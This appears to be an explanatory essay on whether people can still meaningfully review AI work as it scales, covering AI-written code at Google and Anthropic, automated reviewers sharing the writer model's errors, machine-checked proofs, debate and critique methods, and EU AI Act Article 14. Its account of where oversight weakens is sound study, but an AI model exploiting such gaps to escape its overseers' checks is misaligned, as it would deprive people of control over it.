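AI generates 75 percent of Google's new code, up from 25 percent in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. At Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Steering is different from review, however, because an engineer can steer a change by telling an agent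 to try another database and never read the code.

Anthropic measures the share of its research and development that Claude "leads," meaning that Claude can finish most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. That share rose from almost nothing in February to 26 percent in August, according to Huamani's *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). About 90 percent of the work involved collaboration with Claude, so some of the work Claude led must also count as collaboration. Around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering. If each produced one result a day and a person spent ten minutes reviewing each result, reviewing them all would take 625 people eight hours a day.

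The pressure to cut review grows even if the company as a whole speeds up only a little. A ten-day project might include six days of writing code, one of review and three of waiting for experiments. If AI reduces the writing to half a day, the project takes four and a half days, and review's share of the time rises from 10 percent to 22 percent, which a manager looking for further savings will notice.

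Accounts differ on how much the companies have sped up. Google's October report found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, and people were still involved in the parts that AI had begun to automate. But in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's progress (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)). Anthropic expects a drastic acceleration very soon, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

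Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it. The company has already added an automated reviewer, also Claude, that checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they join the main code. Anthropic estimated that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website. Human engineers had missed these bugs, so catching a third of them is a real gain. The estimate does not include false alarms, which take up engineers' time and could lead them to change code that was right.

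An automated reviewer built on the model that wrote the code may also repeat its mistakes. Suppose the model leaves 100 bugs and an independent reviewer would catch two thirds of them, leaving about 33. If 40 of the bugs come from a misunderstanding the reviewer shares, it misses those 40 and 20 of the other 60, so 60 remain. A company could reduce the overlap by using a different developer's model as the reviewer, though models trained on similar data may still share some errors.

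People can sometimes check every result of an AI's work even when they can't check every step. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer overseeing it thought the work would have taken a person four years. A reviewer who spent half an hour on each fix would need about 400 hours, or about a quarter of a working year.

A software company can release a change to 1 percent of its users, watch for failures and restore the old version within minutes. It can therefore withdraw human review in stages and reinstate it more easily than Utah could with prescriptions. But restoring the old version doesn't undo permanent harm, such as a leak of private data.

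### Proofs that a machine can check

Reviewers no longer have to read a mathematical proof if a computer can check it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). He found it with Claude. By his own account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library. Reading one line every ten seconds for 1,500 hours a year, a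 person would need more than 31 years to finish it. The two communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Lean accepts a step in a proof only if it follows from earlier ones under fixed logical rules. A small program called the kernel does the checking, which doesn't require understanding why the proof works. People still have to confirm that the final theorem matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. They can do this by reading the statement and its definitions, which are much shorter than the proof. A reviewer far less capable than the prover can therefore reach a reliable verdict, which a coverage reviewer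 cannot do once the software outperforms her.

Medicine has no equivalent because a checker needs exact premises. In the case of the woman recovering from a broken hip, logic can't establish two of the premises. One is that she can't get out of bed without help, which is a therapist's observation that may be wrong or a week old. The other is that more rehabilitation would benefit her enough to justify the cost, which depends on statistics about other patients and a judgment about value.

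An insurer could still have a machine make the narrower check that a refusal follows from the plan's published criteria and the facts in the record. This check would stop a letter that denied a neck injection for reasons that apply to the middle of the back. But it would also approve a refusal that was wrong because the record was missing a page.

Bauer's paper on European oversight law shows the same limit. He used the proof assistant Lean to check the core logic of his model of how courts treat contract penalties. The check confirms that his conclusions follow from his assumptions about courts, but he calibrated the model's main legal quantities rather than estimating them. He also knows of no court that has yet recognized the legal interest on which the model depends.

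Most software falls between mathematics and medicine. Engineers can specify exactly that a program must return a list in alphabetical order, and a computer can prove that it does. No one can specify everything an airline's booking site should do, so engineers rely on tests, which cover only the situations someone thought of. In the natural sciences, an idea usually has to pass an experimental test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validation as the new bottleneck in the sciences, because agents produce hypotheses faster than anyone can examine them.

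### Helping a weaker judge

Where no proof is possible, a person might still supervise a more capable system with help from other AI. Researchers call this scalable oversight, and they have tried three main techniques. In critique, one model looks for flaws in another's work and shows them to a judge. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks a winner. In decomposition, people or models break a hard question into parts small enough to check.

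All three depend on points being easier to check than to find. Suppose a patient's record runs to 400 pages and the software recommends refusing a drug on the grounds that she never tried a cheaper one. A reviewer with ten minutes can't read the whole record. But if a second model flags a passage on page 212 that mentions six weeks on the cheaper drug, the reviewer can confirm it in 20 seconds.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) describes an experiment that resembles the licensed decision-maker's situation. Judges answered questions about stories they were not allowed to read, after two models that had the text argued for different answers and quoted from it. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. Training the debaters to be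 more persuasive made the human judges more accurate, perhaps because a true answer is easier to support with quotations.

The setting was favorable to debate, though, because each question had a right answer in the story and the judges lacked information more than skill. Debate may help less when the judge can see all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning, or when both debaters share a false belief.

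In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize another model's code. For naturally occurring bugs, evaluators preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63 percent of the time. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. That is a better outcome than many of the medical studies found, perhaps partly because a programmer can check an alleged bug directly.

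Anthropic's more recent experiment concerned training. The researchers wanted a strong model to learn from a weaker supervisor whose answers contain errors. They scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers:

Share of gap recovered = (result − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, recovering a quarter of the gap means scoring 65 percent. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered roughly 23 percent of the gap. A team of Claude agents designed all its own experiments and recovered 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

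The 97 percent result is impressive, but the method is further from a working safeguard than that figure suggests. It didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and they could measure success only because they had the right answers. Someone supervising a system on questions that nobody can answer couldn't measure success this way. People also now have to review research on AI oversight that AI has done.

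Insurers could try these methods now. An insurer could give half of its clinicians an AI critic and compare how many planted errors each group caught and how many correct recommendations each group overturned. The Minnesota bill that would require physicians to attest that no AI was used in the review would prohibit this, even if the critic doubled the number of wrong denials physicians caught.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

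European law already has a general rule on human oversight, covering many sectors at once. Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to systems that the act classes as high-risk, and aims to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights," as Kandikatla and Radeljić quote it. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Bauer lists what the overseers have to be able to do:

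- understand what the system can and can't do
- stay alert to automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override that output
- stop the system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and a separate article requires the organization using the system to assign that oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. The high-risk uses include decisions about jobs, credit, education and the administration of justice. Most of these are separate decisions about one person, much like a coverage refusal. Writing software is not on the list, so Article 14 would not normally cover a coding agent, even if many people depended on its work.

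The coverage mandates require a clinician to make or approve every refusal. Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires only that someone be *able* to override the system, so a person who monitors it without approving each decision can satisfy the rule. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14's general rule is more realistic for software that makes thousands of decisions an hour. It also includes the power to stop the whole system, which a reviewer who can only reject individual files doesn't have.

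Article 14's weakness is that a company can show it appointed and trained an overseer without establishing that she would notice a wrong answer. Bauer adds that this ability decays "precisely when the system is good," because the overseer gets so little practice. The European Commission seems aware of the problem. Under its draft guidelines, adding a person who can't in fact overturn the output doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. A regulator could plant errors to check whether an overseer catches them, and Article 14 would be a stronger rule if it required such a test.

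Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, proposes that sellers of AI-assisted services promise to pay if their work fails, since a seller without real human backup would find the promise too expensive. The payment has to exceed the loss, because customers can't always prove a failure. If a job is worth €100,000 and the customer can prove half of all failures, the payment must be €200,000. If the tool that checks the work misses the same kinds of errors as the AI that produced it, and the customer can prove only a quarter of failures, the payment must be €400,000. Bauer says American courts would enforce only compensation for the actual loss, so the idea would probably not work in the United States, which has the coverage mandates.

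Little of this has been tried, because the high-risk duties have not started. They were due on August 2, 2026, for the uses described above, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that other European safety laws already cover, the amendment postponed the duties to August 2, 2028.

### Useful institutions or false assurance

One argument for rules like the coverage mandates is that they build institutions other fields could use. Regulators in several states can already audit insurers' software or collect figures on its use, and Utah has learned to consult its medical board before a pilot starts. A general law on AI agents would need people who know how to inspect a system, collect records and order a company to stop, and training them is easier if they start with a narrow problem. AI companies are beginning to accept similar scrutiny.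 Huamani reports that Anthropic has agreed to have outside evaluators work inside the company.

The opposing view is that legislators will learn the wrong lesson from the mandates. If they accept an insurer's software because a person signs off on its decisions, they may accept AI agents at a bank or power company on the same basis, even though the signer there would be even less likely to understand what she approved. This extends Ben Green's objection that oversight rules make faulty tools look safe. The argument is most convincing for agents, because approving each of their steps fails even if the reviewer is diligent, has plenty of time and wants to find mistakes.

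Speed is also a problem for the first view. The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth are about three years old and not due for trial until late 2027. According to Anthropic, the length of task that AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. If that continued for three years, tasks would become about 500 times as long. A court would then be judging a kind of software that nobody had used for years. Regulators who can inspect and suspend a system can act sooner, but only if they have staff who understand the current system.

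Both views can be right about different parts of the same law. Audit powers, records, appeals and a named person responsible would be useful for almost any AI system, and the wider human reasons for keeping a person in charge also apply outside medicine. The requirement for a signature on each case transfers only to decisions that resemble a coverage refusal and to the few steps in an AI agent's work that nobody can undo. Even there, most of the state laws require no evidence that the signer catches mistakes. An insurance department that had tested its reviewers with planted errors, rather than only counting their signatures, could help a banking regulator run similar tests on the engineers who approve AI-written code.
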